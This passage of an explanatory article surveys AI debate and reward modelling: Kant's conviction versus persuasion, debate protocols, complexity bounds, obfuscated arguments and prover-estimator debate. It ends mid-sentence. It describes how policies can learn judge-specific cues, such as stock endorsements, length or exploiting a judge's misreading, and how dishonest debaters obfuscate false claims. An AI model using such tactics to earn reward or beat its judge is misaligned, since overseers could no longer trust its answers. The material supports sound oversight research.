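# Persuading the judge or proving the point in AI debate and reward modelling

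## Grounds that hold for any judge and cues that work on one

Reward modelling and AI debate train AI systems using a judge's assessments of their answers. Developers use these methods when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, such as a helpful explanation or the right reading of a long document. The judge may be a person, a language model or a smaller model built for scoring. It evaluates an answer or picks the better of two, and training makes the system more likely to produce answers like those the judge favoured.

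Researchers call the system under training the policy, and its objective fits on one line. For questions $q$ from some collection $D$, and answers $a$ that the policy $\pi$ produces, training pushes up

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\; a\sim \pi(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,J(q,a)\,]$$

where $J(q,a)$ is the judge's score. Correctness does not occur in the expression. It enters only through $J$, to the extent that the score goes up when an answer is right. If the score also goes up with length, with a confident tone or with agreement with the judge's own opinions, then long, confident and agreeable answers earn reward too, including on questions where they are wrong. This takes no intention to deceive. The procedure reinforces whatever won, for whatever reason it won.

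A judge-specific cue is a feature that sways a particular judge but has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Verifiable justification is support that anyone can confirm is correct, using a procedure that ignores who wrote it and how it is phrased. The central question in much of the research on debate and reward models is whether training can make justification earn more reward than cues.

### The judge's place in training

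The most familiar arrangement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, and the reward model's scores then train the policy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give a practical reason for using a reward model: human time is expensive, so a predictor of human judgement has to handle most cases. The reward model is therefore also a judge, with tendencies learned from the people whose preferences it predicts and probably some of its own.

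RLHF can train AI systems to do things people cannot do themselves. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it did one. But the method fails when the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the judge to notice. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for such cases. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. Each system trains to maximise its own chance of winning, which lowers the other's. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

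The hope is easy to state. As models get better at producing arguments that convince and are wrong, a judge alone will miss more of them, and an opponent with a stake in the outcome can point them out; that is the case *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) makes for the method. (The word "debate" also names an unrelated technique in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote.)

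Researchers compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed, to find out whether the opponent in a debate contributes anything. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the consultant defends one of two options and the judge may question it. Some experimenters assign the option, while in "open" consultancy the consultant chooses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the open version as the cleaner baseline because an assigned consultant must sometimes argue for a falsehood. Consultancy is also a rough stand-in for ordinary RLHF, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses it this way, with one expert arguing for one candidate answer.

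### Conviction, persuasion and the audience

Immanuel Kant's distinction between conviction and persuasion captures the difference between a ground and a cue. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (from A820/B848), he writes that holding something to be true is an event in a person's mind, which may rest on objective grounds but always needs subjective causes too. If the judgement is valid for everyone who possesses reason, its ground is objectively sufficient, and Kant calls holding it true conviction. If it has its ground "only in the special character of the subject", he calls it persuasion. He considers persuasion an illusion because the person mistakes a ground in himself for one in the object.

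Conviction and persuasion feel the same to the person judging. Kant therefore proposes communicating the judgement to other people to see whether their reason finds it valid too. True judgements all agree with the object and so with one another, and when people of differing character agree, there is "at least a presumption" that their agreement rests on the object. This test can expose a merely private ground but cannot produce conviction. Kant also says we can expose persuasion by explaining the judgement entirely by its causes in the mind, without reference to the character of the object. Even then, he adds, a person remains somewhat liable to the illusion if its cause is "inherent in our nature".

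He also describes a betting test. Someone who speaks with complete assurance may willingly stake one ducat on his opinion, but realize when asked to stake ten that he could be wrong. The test measures how firmly a person holds a belief, which is useful to know about a judge, but a firmly held illusion would also pass.

Scholars disagree about how persuasion fits with Kant's other categories of opinion, belief and knowledge. On the usual reading, a persuaded person is certain and wrongly thinks he has objective grounds. Gava's *Kant on Conviction and Persuasion* argues that persuasion covers any case in which someone misjudges his grounds, whether he holds a tentative opinion or is certain. This wider reading suits the training of AI systems better, since a judge's score is often a matter of degree. If a judge rates an answer 60 per cent likely to be right but would have said 50 had it been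 shorter, the ten-point difference is due to persuasion.

In *The New Rhetoric*, a 1958 treatise on argumentation, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguish persuasive from convincing arguments by their audience. A persuasive argument "only claims validity for a particular audience", while a convincing one "presumes to gain the adherence of every rational being", whom they call the universal audience. ICAR's reference entry *Persuade, Convince* notes that this definition is stipulative, since the two words are close to synonyms in everyday use. No one could poll the universal audience. Its agreement is a matter of right, meaning that everyone who understands the reasons ought to accept the conclusion, whether or not they do.

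Kant's definition sorts judgements by their grounds, while Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's sorts arguments by the assent they claim. Course notes on the book, hosted by McMaster University, observe that the assent claimed reflects the speaker's aspirations and leaves open whether the argument is any good. The speaker has to imagine the universal audience from what he knows of other people, and he can imagine it wrongly. *Perelman’s Universal Audience* (2002) adds that a universality of fact cannot be achieved, and that a universality of right tends in practice to be limited to the educated few who can follow the argument.

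Kant describes the kind of verdict we want from a judge in a training run, one grounded in the answer itself. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca warn about relying on one listener's assent. In a 1950 article, which Bolduc and Frank (2023) translate into English in *The Intellectual and Cultural Origins*, they remark that questioning a single interlocutor step by step produces an illusion. Because the interlocutor has accepted each step, the speaker supposes that the discussion has moved beyond opinion and reached truth. A policy whose reward comes from one judge is likewise addressing a single listener.

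### Three tests on one claim

Suppose a policy has written a short Python function, `average`, which adds up the numbers in a list and divides by how many there are. If the list is empty, this means dividing by zero. The documentation requires the function to return `None`, which stands for "no value", in that case. The policy claims that its function handles an empty list correctly.

The claim could reach the judge with a one-line test that calls the function on an empty list and checks that the result is `None`, with the sentence "senior engineers agree", or with four paragraphs of fluent, assured explanation. Suppose also that there are two versions of the function, a sound one with a line that returns `None` when the list is empty and a faulty one that lacks this line and crashes.

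In the swap test, an experimenter attaches the same feature first to the right answer and then to the wrong one, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the verdict changes with it. Suppose a judge comparing two versions of some code picks the sound version when "senior engineers agree" appears under it, but picks the faulty version when the sentence is moved there. We can then explain the verdict without mentioning the code, and Kant thought that this kind of explanation would expose a persuasion. If the judge had picked the sound version both times, the sentence would have made no difference to the choice, at least for that pair. Because judges are erratic, a single pair shows little, and experimenters with human judges have used a statistical version of the comparison.

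The four paragraphs of explanation are harder to swap cleanly between the sound and faulty versions of the code. An explanation of the faulty version can be just as long and confident, but it can't truthfully point to a line that handles the empty list, so it has to misdescribe the code or change the subject. Long explanations usually mix cues with checkable statements, and to separate them the experimenter has to vary the tone while keeping the content fixed.

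The line of test code gives an error when anyone runs it on the faulty function, so the faulty function cannot come with a passing test. But the text of the test can be copied next to the faulty function as easily as any sentence. Support that can be checked therefore protects a verdict only if someone checks it. If the judge reads the code but never runs it, the policy can earn reward for tests that look right.

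The engineers' endorsement can still be a rational ground for belief, though, even if the judge has checked nothing. People often rely on testimony, and reasonably so. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* quotes the philosopher H. H. Price's estimate that in nine cases out of ten we give at least some credence to what we hear or read. The same chapter suggests why logicians nonetheless insist on separating the argument from the person: people may too easily let personal characteristics overwhelm their view of the premises. Both points are right, and an example shows how they fit together. Suppose the judge begins with even odds that the function is sound, and that real engineers who had read the code would endorse a sound function nine times in ten and a faulty one three times in ten. Their endorsement then multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.3 = 3$, so the judge should be 75 per cent confident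 that the function is sound.

Suppose the policy is rewarded for the sentence and learns to write it under every function. The sentence then appears with probability 1 whether or not the code works, so the likelihood ratio is $1/1$ and the odds that the code works do not change. Testimony is a ground as long as it depends on the facts, and training on verdicts tends to destroy that dependence wherever the words take no effort to produce. A judge who fails the swap test need not be foolish. He may be applying a habit that served him well among honest colleagues, but his verdict is still a bad training signal.

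The transfer test checks whether what persuades one judge also persuades others. If the engineers' sentence sways a beginner but not experienced programmers, it was a cue specific to the beginner. This is Kant's experiment of trying one's grounds on the understanding of others, and, as he recognized, it detects only what is private to one judge. It can miss a shared bias, which sways many judges in the same way. Four confident paragraphs may well sway the beginner, most of the experienced programmers and several language models, even though their length and confidence are no reason to believe the answer.

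Agreement among judges is stronger evidence when they make mistakes independently. If five judges each accept a faulty function one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, all five accept the same faulty function with probability $0.2^5$, or about three times in ten thousand. But if a single cue fools all of them on one faulty function in ten, they will unanimously accept at least one in ten, however many similar judges join the panel. Shared mistakes are plausible because human judges have a common psychology and language models share much of their training text. Policies have learned cues from one judge that also worked on others.

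Failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because a specialist may correctly accept a proof that nobody else in the room can follow. The natural fix is to count only competent judges, but this brings back the difficulty with the universal audience. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca allow a speaker to disqualify dissenters when they are few, or to appeal to an elite when they are many. An experimenter who does the same after seeing the verdicts can make any argument pass. The experimenter therefore has to set the standard of competence before seeing the verdicts, and base it on something other than agreement with the argument being tested.

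An independent check is a procedure that confirms the support or fails to, without regard to author or style, and it needs no further judges of the ordinary kind. *The New Rhetoric* opens by describing something close to this, which it calls demonstration. In a formal system, it must be possible to establish "even mechanically" whether an expression follows from the axioms by the rules, and the logician need not consider where the axioms came from. Argumentation, by contrast, aims to win the adherence of minds. Kant exempted empirical claims and mathematics from his critique of reason on similar grounds. Empirical claims are tested against experience, and mathematics has to exhibit its concepts so concretely that anything arbitrary is immediately obvious.

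Running the line of test code is a check of this kind. The computer executes it the same way regardless of who wrote it or what comments surround it. Checking the four paragraphs takes more work, because a reader has to ignore the tone and go through them sentence by sentence. The reader can confirm from the code that the function returns early when the list is empty, but there is nothing to confirm in the word "robust". Checking the claim about the engineers would require a review log with names and dates, and even that would establish only that they agreed.

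The check is also narrow. It fully supports the claim about empty lists but doesn't show whether the function can average anything, since a function that returned `None` for every list would also pass.

It also depends on the documentation. Without the sentence that requires `None`, arithmetic doesn't determine what the average of no numbers should be. An engineer who fears silent mistakes wants the function to stop with an error, while one whose report must finish overnight wants it to return something and carry on. Each could write a test that their preferred version passes. These evaluators lack a shared premise, and the same is true for much of what developers want from human feedback, such as tact or the right balance between caution and help.

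Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca thought such cases were common enough to undermine Kant's distinction. In the 1950 article they quote his definitions and conclude that the opposition "cannot suffice" outside a narrow rationalism. If only experience and formal reasoning count as proof, then every plea in court and every political speech is mere suggestion, like a slogan. They noted that some writers on propaganda accepted this conclusion, while some lawyers avoided it by applying the word "logic" to arguments that no logician would accept. Kant himself had allowed for something in between. He says of his moral faith that one may declare "I am morally certain" but never "it is morally certain". Gava points out that Kant treats such beliefs as only privately valid but still sometimes calls them convictions.

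The objection shows that failure to transfer isn't enough to identify a feature as a cue, because judges with different values may reach different verdicts without any bias. The swap test doesn't require judges to share values. If an engineer prefers the version that stops with an error, but changes sides whenever the longer explanation moves to the other version, length is deciding the verdict, whichever policy on empty lists is better. Parts of a dispute about values can also be checked independently. Anyone can run the overnight report to see whether the error stops it, and once the engineers have said what they care about, anyone can check whether their conclusion follows.

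## Debate as a proof that a weak judge can check

Running one line of test code settles one narrow claim. A long answer may rest on thousands of such claims, far more than a judge has time to check. In theory, debate lets the judge check only one of them, as long as a capable opponent chooses which one.

### Splitting a claim until one step is left

Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's opening move was the best one, because that depends on a vast tree of possible continuations. But the amateur can watch two professionals play the game out and count the score at the end. The game follows only one path through the tree, but its result is evidence about the whole tree because each player was looking for a path that would beat the other. A debate likewise follows a single path through a tree of possible arguments.

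In the version of debate suited to proofs, one debater, the proposer, makes a claim and splits it into parts that together imply it. The judge confirms that they do. The other debater, the challenger, picks a part to dispute, which the proposer then splits in the same way. They continue until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to decide directly, and this decision settles the debate.

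Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries with a true total of 51,307, and the proposer claims that the total is 51,407. The proposer has to give a total for each half. It gives 25,600 for entries 1 to 512 and 25,807 for entries 513 to 1,024, and the judge confirms that these add up to 51,407. The challenger has also added up the entries and knows that the second half comes to 25,707, so it disputes that half. The proposer then gives totals for entries 513 to 768 and 769 to 1,024, and the challenger again picks the false one. Each round halves the number of entries in dispute, so after ten rounds only one is left, and the proposer has claimed that this entry, number 813, is 161. The judge looks up entry 813 in the ledger and finds that it is 61.

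This works because two correct subtotals can't add up to a wrong total. The proposer can put its whole error of 100 in one half or 50 in each, but at least one half must be wrong in every round. If the proposer had told the truth, every subtotal would have been right, and the challenger would have ended at a correct entry whichever halves it chose. The judge does ten additions and looks up one entry, while adding up the whole ledger would have taken 1,023 additions. The debaters' fluency and confidence don't affect those eleven checks.

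The judge must be able to see the entry. Irving and colleagues note that debating a coin flip is useless if the coin stays hidden. The proposer must also stand by what it has said. In their example about where to go on holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the Alaska debater had switched to Hawaii instead of finding fault with Bali, it should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

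The same paper includes a small experiment in which two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images when the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, but on only 74.4 per cent when it could change its answer during the game. The classifier identified 59.4 per cent of images correctly from six random pixels. Irving and colleagues did not test a single player choosing pixels unopposed, so we can't tell how much of the gain over random pixels came from having an opponent.

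### What more rounds make possible

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, offers a way to describe which problems this method can solve. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing time.

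A judge without any help can answer only the questions that $H$ can solve by itself. If a single AI system may hand the judge a certificate $x$, the judge can supervise every question of the form

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$$

These questions make up the class NP, in which a correct "yes" comes with something short that the judge can check. A school may find it very hard to work out whether a timetable without clashes exists, but anyone can check a proposed timetable for clashes. Irving and colleagues compare this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a person can recognize a backflip, for example, without being able to program one.

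A certificate is less useful for showing that something is the best of its kind, because the judge would have to rule out every alternative. Allowing one rebuttal $y$ helps with this:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

The judge can now supervise claims that some proposal survives every objection. Suppose the judge can compare any two holiday destinations. One debater names a destination and the other tries to name a better one, so the first can be sure of winning only by naming the best. Complexity theorists call the class of problems with this structure $\Sigma_2\mathsf{P}$.

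When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves and counting the primes below $2^n$. In a debate about the number of primes, the proposer states how many there are in the whole range and in each half, the challenger disputes a half, and after $n$ halvings the judge tests a single number for primality. For $n=1{,}000$, the debate takes a thousand rounds, although no computer could ever check every number in the range. Most computer scientists believe, although nobody has proved, that PSPACE contains questions outside NP.

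Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They do conclude from them that a weak judge need not limit what we can supervise. Some questions do not split as neatly as a sum. If each step of a simulation involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable, and the challenger has no false step to point to. Weighing several kinds of evidence is also hard. Irving and colleagues say that focusing on one consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not work in general.

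### An honest debater with limited time

To win the debate about primes, the challenger has to know how many primes there are in half of an enormous range. The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger can count them. A trained model's computing power is limited, and if honesty wins only with unlimited computation, training may well favour dishonesty.

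Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore limit the computation of the honest debater, the one arguing for the correct answer. If solving the problem takes $T$ steps, the honest debater in their protocol can win in a number of steps proportional to $T\log T$, which is little more than solving the problem takes. It wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When people's answers are predictable, the number of questions they have to answer doesn't grow with $T$. The name "doubly efficient" refers to the modest demands on both the honest debater and the judge.

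The protocol avoids the repeated halving. In the ledger example, the proposer would write down the running total after each of the 1,024 entries. The challenger would compute the running totals itself, compare them with the proposer's, and point to line 813, where the proposer's total jumps by 161. The judge would then look at two running totals and one entry. In general, the proposer writes out every step of its computation, the challenger names one faulty step, and the judge checks that step against the earlier ones it depends on.

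Some steps call for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks an AI system to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and to leave out any with clear methodological flaws. People have to judge whether a flaw is clear. The theory represents these people by a human judgement oracle, a black box that takes a short question and returns yes or no. The debaters predict the oracle's answers as they work, and people answer only when the challenger disputes a prediction.

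The black box is also why the theory needs two debaters. Without it, a single prover would be enough, by a long-established theorem: a prover questioned at random can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true claim in PSPACE, while false claims almost always fail. The proofs depend on an exact mathematical description of every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false once computations may consult a black box. Having two competing debaters makes efficient checking possible again. This is a substantial reason to prefer debate to a single advocate on questions that involve human judgement.

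People also disagree, so a second version of the protocol lets the oracle answer at random, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. The proposer might say that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study. If the challenger disputes this, the judge polls raters and compares the result with the proposer's figure. Small errors in such figures could add up over a long computation, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most a small amount $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$. An average of many people's opinions satisfies this with a small $K$, but whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because a single changed answer flips the result.

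The number of human answers in this version grows with $K^2$ and does not depend on $T$. But even with $K$ close to 1, the constants in the published protocol come to about 20 million human answers for one disputed step. The proof is about how the number grows, and smaller constants may be possible. The team also formalized the theorem, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

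A greater obstacle is that the proposer must write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that an AI system that writes software would have to produce documentation so complete that it answers every plausible criticism of every piece of the code. A model may reach the answer by a much shorter route. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by members of the same team, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data, where an argument in human terms might be about as long as the training data itself. The honest debater would then need time proportional to the length of that argument, so the guarantee would have no practical use.

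### How little the judge has to read

The judge can ignore nearly all of a very long argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly how much the judge needs to read. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the question's input and the debate transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when one debater plays honestly and well. The definition puts no limit on how much the debaters write.

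Their upper bound comes from the same trick of pointing to an error. We can lay out a computation on bits as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. If the circuit has $s$ gates, the proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge needs $\log_2 s$ bits to read this number, since each bit halves the remaining candidates. After that the judge reads three more bits, namely the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The total is

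$$\log_2 s+3$$

For a circuit with a billion gates, this comes to about 33 bits. The logarithm appears because the judge only needs the address of the error, and ten bits are enough to name one of 1,024 ledger entries. This is also why ten halvings were enough to reach entry 813.

The judge can't read much less and still decide correctly. Suppose the judge reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those already read. Over all possible debates, it can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different positions. If the answer can depend on any of the $n$ bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach all $n$ of them, so $\ell$ must exceed $\log_2 n$. Letting the judge choose positions at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this bound by only about three bits.

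Brown-Cohen and colleagues use these two arguments to prove their main theorem. The questions that a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed hint for each input length. So if debate can settle a question efficiently, the judge needs to read very few bits.

They illustrate the result by saying an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is somewhat too optimistic, because 20 is the lower bound, $\log_2 10^6$, and the upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. For a circuit with $n^2$ gates, the formula gives 43 bits. Both numbers are tiny compared with a million, but neither counts the debaters' work. The theorem again allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound still holds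 when that power is limited, or when the judge has to answer questions about human values.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

All of these protocols need a challenger who knows where the error is. In the ledger, the challenger can find out by adding up half the entries. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could locate the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

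They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that its publishers made by multiplying two secret primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding those factors. No known method can find them in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so in a slightly tidied version of the example, the debater picks some number $X$ below the square root and makes two claims:

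1. RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no factor between $X$ and its square root.

Together these claims imply that the number is prime, and the judge rightly accepts the split. Both debaters have run the fast test, so both know that a factor exists and that one of the claims is false. But the dishonest debater has chosen $X$ so that the factor seems equally likely to lie on either side, and the honest debater can only guess which side to pick. If it could reliably pick the right one, it could repeat the process and factor RSA-2048.

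There are roughly $2^{1024}$ numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, so narrowing them to one takes about 1,024 halvings. An honest debater who guesses every time has about one chance in $2^{1024}$ of reaching the factor. Otherwise the debate ends at a number that doesn't divide RSA-2048. The judge does the division, correctly finds that the dishonest debater was right about this number, and declares that debater the winner.

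Dishonest challengers could defeat sound arguments if a proposer lost whenever a challenger insisted that its argument had a flaw, even one that nobody could find. In the same debate, the honest debater can argue that the fast test is reliable by proving a lemma and showing that the test works if the lemma is true. The dishonest debater can reply that one of these two parts must be wrong, although it can't say which. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it contains an error somewhere. If the judge checks steps at random, it will find that every step of the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one.

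Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and checking the proof is comparatively easy, so failing to find an error in the proof is some evidence that it is sound. Their physics examples, about icebergs and a ball on a string, were more worrying because the sound arguments looked much like the unsound ones. Two honest arguments ran to around 30 steps with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

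They also give a general recipe, which is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false claim $F$, take some statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and claim both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". If $A$ is true, the second claim is false, and if $A$ is false, the first one is. Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody who is unsure about $A$ knows which. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way with further uncertain statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know which one it is, and not knowing helps, because an opponent can't find out by questioning it.

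Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can trust only the conclusions it could verify with that power. The class of problems that debate can settle then shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also flip coins. This is a large loss, because an expert can often be justifiably confident of an answer without being able to write down, in any reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

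The doubly-efficient protocol avoids obfuscation because the whole argument is written out and the honest debater has time to go through it. Shortening the argument brings the problem back. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, and explaining any one of them in human terms takes another 1,000 steps. Writing everything out takes a million steps. The proposer could instead write only the 1,000 steps of the plan and the 1,000 steps that explain whichever one the challenger disputes, for a total of 2,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how this fails if the model has no shortcut for the answers to the plan's 1,000 steps. The proposer can get exactly one of them wrong without knowing which, and the challenger can find it only by expanding all of them, which again takes a million steps. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this by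 having the challenger assign probabilities to the proposer's claims instead of finding the false one.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

Each of these protocols ends with a judge deciding one small step, and the proofs assume that the decision is correct. This is a safe assumption when the step is an addition or a logic gate. When the step is a question for the human judgement oracle, the assumption is part of the definition of a correct answer. In the doubly-efficient theorem, the correct answer is whatever the computation would produce if the oracle answered every question put to it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* states that the aim is for training by debate to create the same incentives that unlimited human judgement would.

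Unlimited human judgement can still be biased. Suppose most raters overlook methodological flaws when a study comes from a famous university. In the caffeine review, the honest debater, as the theorem defines it, is the one that predicts the raters' answer, so it will say that a flawed study from such a university is sound, and it will win. Letting the oracle answer at random allows for disagreement among raters but doesn't correct a bias that most of them share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the oracle is likely to be flawed in practice, especially when a reward model stands in for people, and leave open what debate can achieve when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

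Debate reduces the room for judge-specific cues. A policy that writes four pages for a single judge can use length and tone throughout, whereas a debater in these protocols has to influence the answer to one short question, with an opponent watching. But the debaters help choose that question, and training that rewards winning also rewards finding questions the judge will get wrong. Suppose the judge in the ledger example always reads a 1 in this bookkeeper's handwriting as a 7, and that entry 813, which is 61, contains the only 1 in the ledger. The proposer can add 6 to the true total and put the whole error into entry 813. At every round the challenger finds only one false half to dispute, and following these halves leads to entry 813, where the judge reads 67 and declares the proposer right. A judge who checked one entry at random would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of making this mistake.

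It is also unclear how well people can judge a small step taken out of a long argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, where the dispute has narrowed to whether one line follows from three others. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is could still see that the line follows. They expect this to make readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't understand. People also have belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest screening judges, training them or taking a majority vote, though a vote can't correct a bias that most of the judges share.

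Irving and colleagues infer from the PSPACE theorem that if judges are good enough, only the debaters' capacity limits debate. They leave it to experiments to determine whether people are good enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a structured argument for safety from the UK AI Security Institute, accordingly lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

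## Debate protocols that reject fragile arguments

In the ledger example, the judge misread one entry out of 1,024, and a false total won. A sum is fragile because changing any entry changes the result. An obfuscated argument is fragile too, since its conclusion fails if a single claim among a thousand is false. Some newer protocols therefore accept an argument only if its conclusion would still hold despite some error in its parts.

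Unlike a sum, some arguments can contain an error and still reach the right conclusion. Suppose we accept that a drug works if at least seven of twelve studies are sound and favour it, and eight meet that standard. Someone who wrongly dismisses one of the eight will still conclude that the drug works, but someone who wrongly dismisses two will not.

### Betting on the estimator's mistakes

In the protocols described so far, a challenger who couldn't find the false part of an argument lost. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with such obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, answers the question and splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, so it gains nothing from a flaw that neither debater can find.

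Before the first round, the prover answers yes or no and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a provisional answer, and the prover earns a small reward if this matches its own. Each round then has four steps:

1. The prover declares the estimator's probability for the current claim too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
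2. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. A random draw from these probabilities gives each subclaim a provisional answer. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, combines them into a provisional answer to the current claim, and the prover wins or loses according to how this compares with the estimator's earlier probability.
4. The prover picks one subclaim to debate in the next round.

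In the last round the judge answers the remaining question directly. If we count rounds down from $d$ to 0, the prover's reward in round $k$ is

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,s_k\,(v_k-\hat p_k)$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and $v_k$ is the provisional answer (the judge's answer when $k=0$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The sign $s_k$ is $+1$ if the prover called the probability too low, $-1$ if it called it too high and 0 otherwise. The protocol parameter $\rho$ is the factor by which the stakes grow each round. The reward before the first round is $\rho^{-(d+1)}$. In the later rounds, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

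In the example with twelve studies, $\rho=4$ and the judge can assess a single study, so $d=1$. The prover truthfully answers that the drug works. An honest estimator who knows the drug works agrees with certainty, and the prover earns $1/16$ and nothing afterwards.

A dishonest estimator might put the probability at only 0.2, which cuts the prover's expected first reward to 0.0125. The prover calls the probability too low and lists the twelve studies. If the estimator now admits that eight of them support the drug, the provisional answer is certain to be yes, and the prover gains a quarter of 0.8, which is 0.2. The estimator could instead claim an 80 per cent chance that two of the eight studies are unsound, without specifying which. This keeps the probability of a majority in the drug's favour at 0.2, but it gives each of the eight studies a probability of only 0.8 of being sound. The prover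 picks any of them, the judge finds it sound, and the prover again gains 0.2. Either way the prover expects 0.2125 in total, and the estimator would have done better to be honest.

### How much may depend on one part

The estimator's lie failed because it takes two unsound studies to change the majority, which puts a large error on each study's probability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that 50 out of 99 papers support a conclusion, where one unsound paper would be enough to change the majority. To keep its probability for the claim at 0.2, an estimator can report an 80 per cent chance that one of the fifty papers is unsound, which lowers each paper's probability only to 0.984. Under the same rules, the prover then gains 0.016 from the judge and expects 0.0285 in total, less than half of what it would have earned from an honest estimator,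 even though it told the truth and knew the status of every paper.

The condition that rules out such cases is $\rho$-stability. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let $M$ be the rule that combines them. Now replace $z$ with random answers $z'$, in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$ and every way of choosing such random answers,

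$$\Pr[M(z')\neq M(z)]\le \rho\,\epsilon$$

The definition limits how often each answer is wrong but allows the errors to occur together in the most damaging pattern. For the twelve studies, that pattern is to overturn two of the eight favourable ones, chosen at random. Each favourable study is then wrong a quarter of the time, but the majority is overturned every time, so $\rho=4$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get the same number for a large literature in which two thirds of the studies support a drug, since overturning the majority means overturning a sixth of all studies. If 50 of 99 papers are favourable, $\rho$ is 50.

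If a conclusion needs all $q$ of its subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is $q$, its worst possible value. Mathematical proofs have this form, and so does the ledger, where both halves must be right in each of the ten rounds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct this part of the theory because the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error. That preprint also defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one answer given others), while the July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each answer by itself). Marginal probabilities match the protocol because, when the prover picks a subclaim, the estimator's marginal probability for that subclaim carries over into the next round.

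The corrected theorem has two parts. Completeness concerns a prover who can answer every subclaim that may come up and whose splits are all $\rho$-stable. Such a prover can expect a payoff of at least

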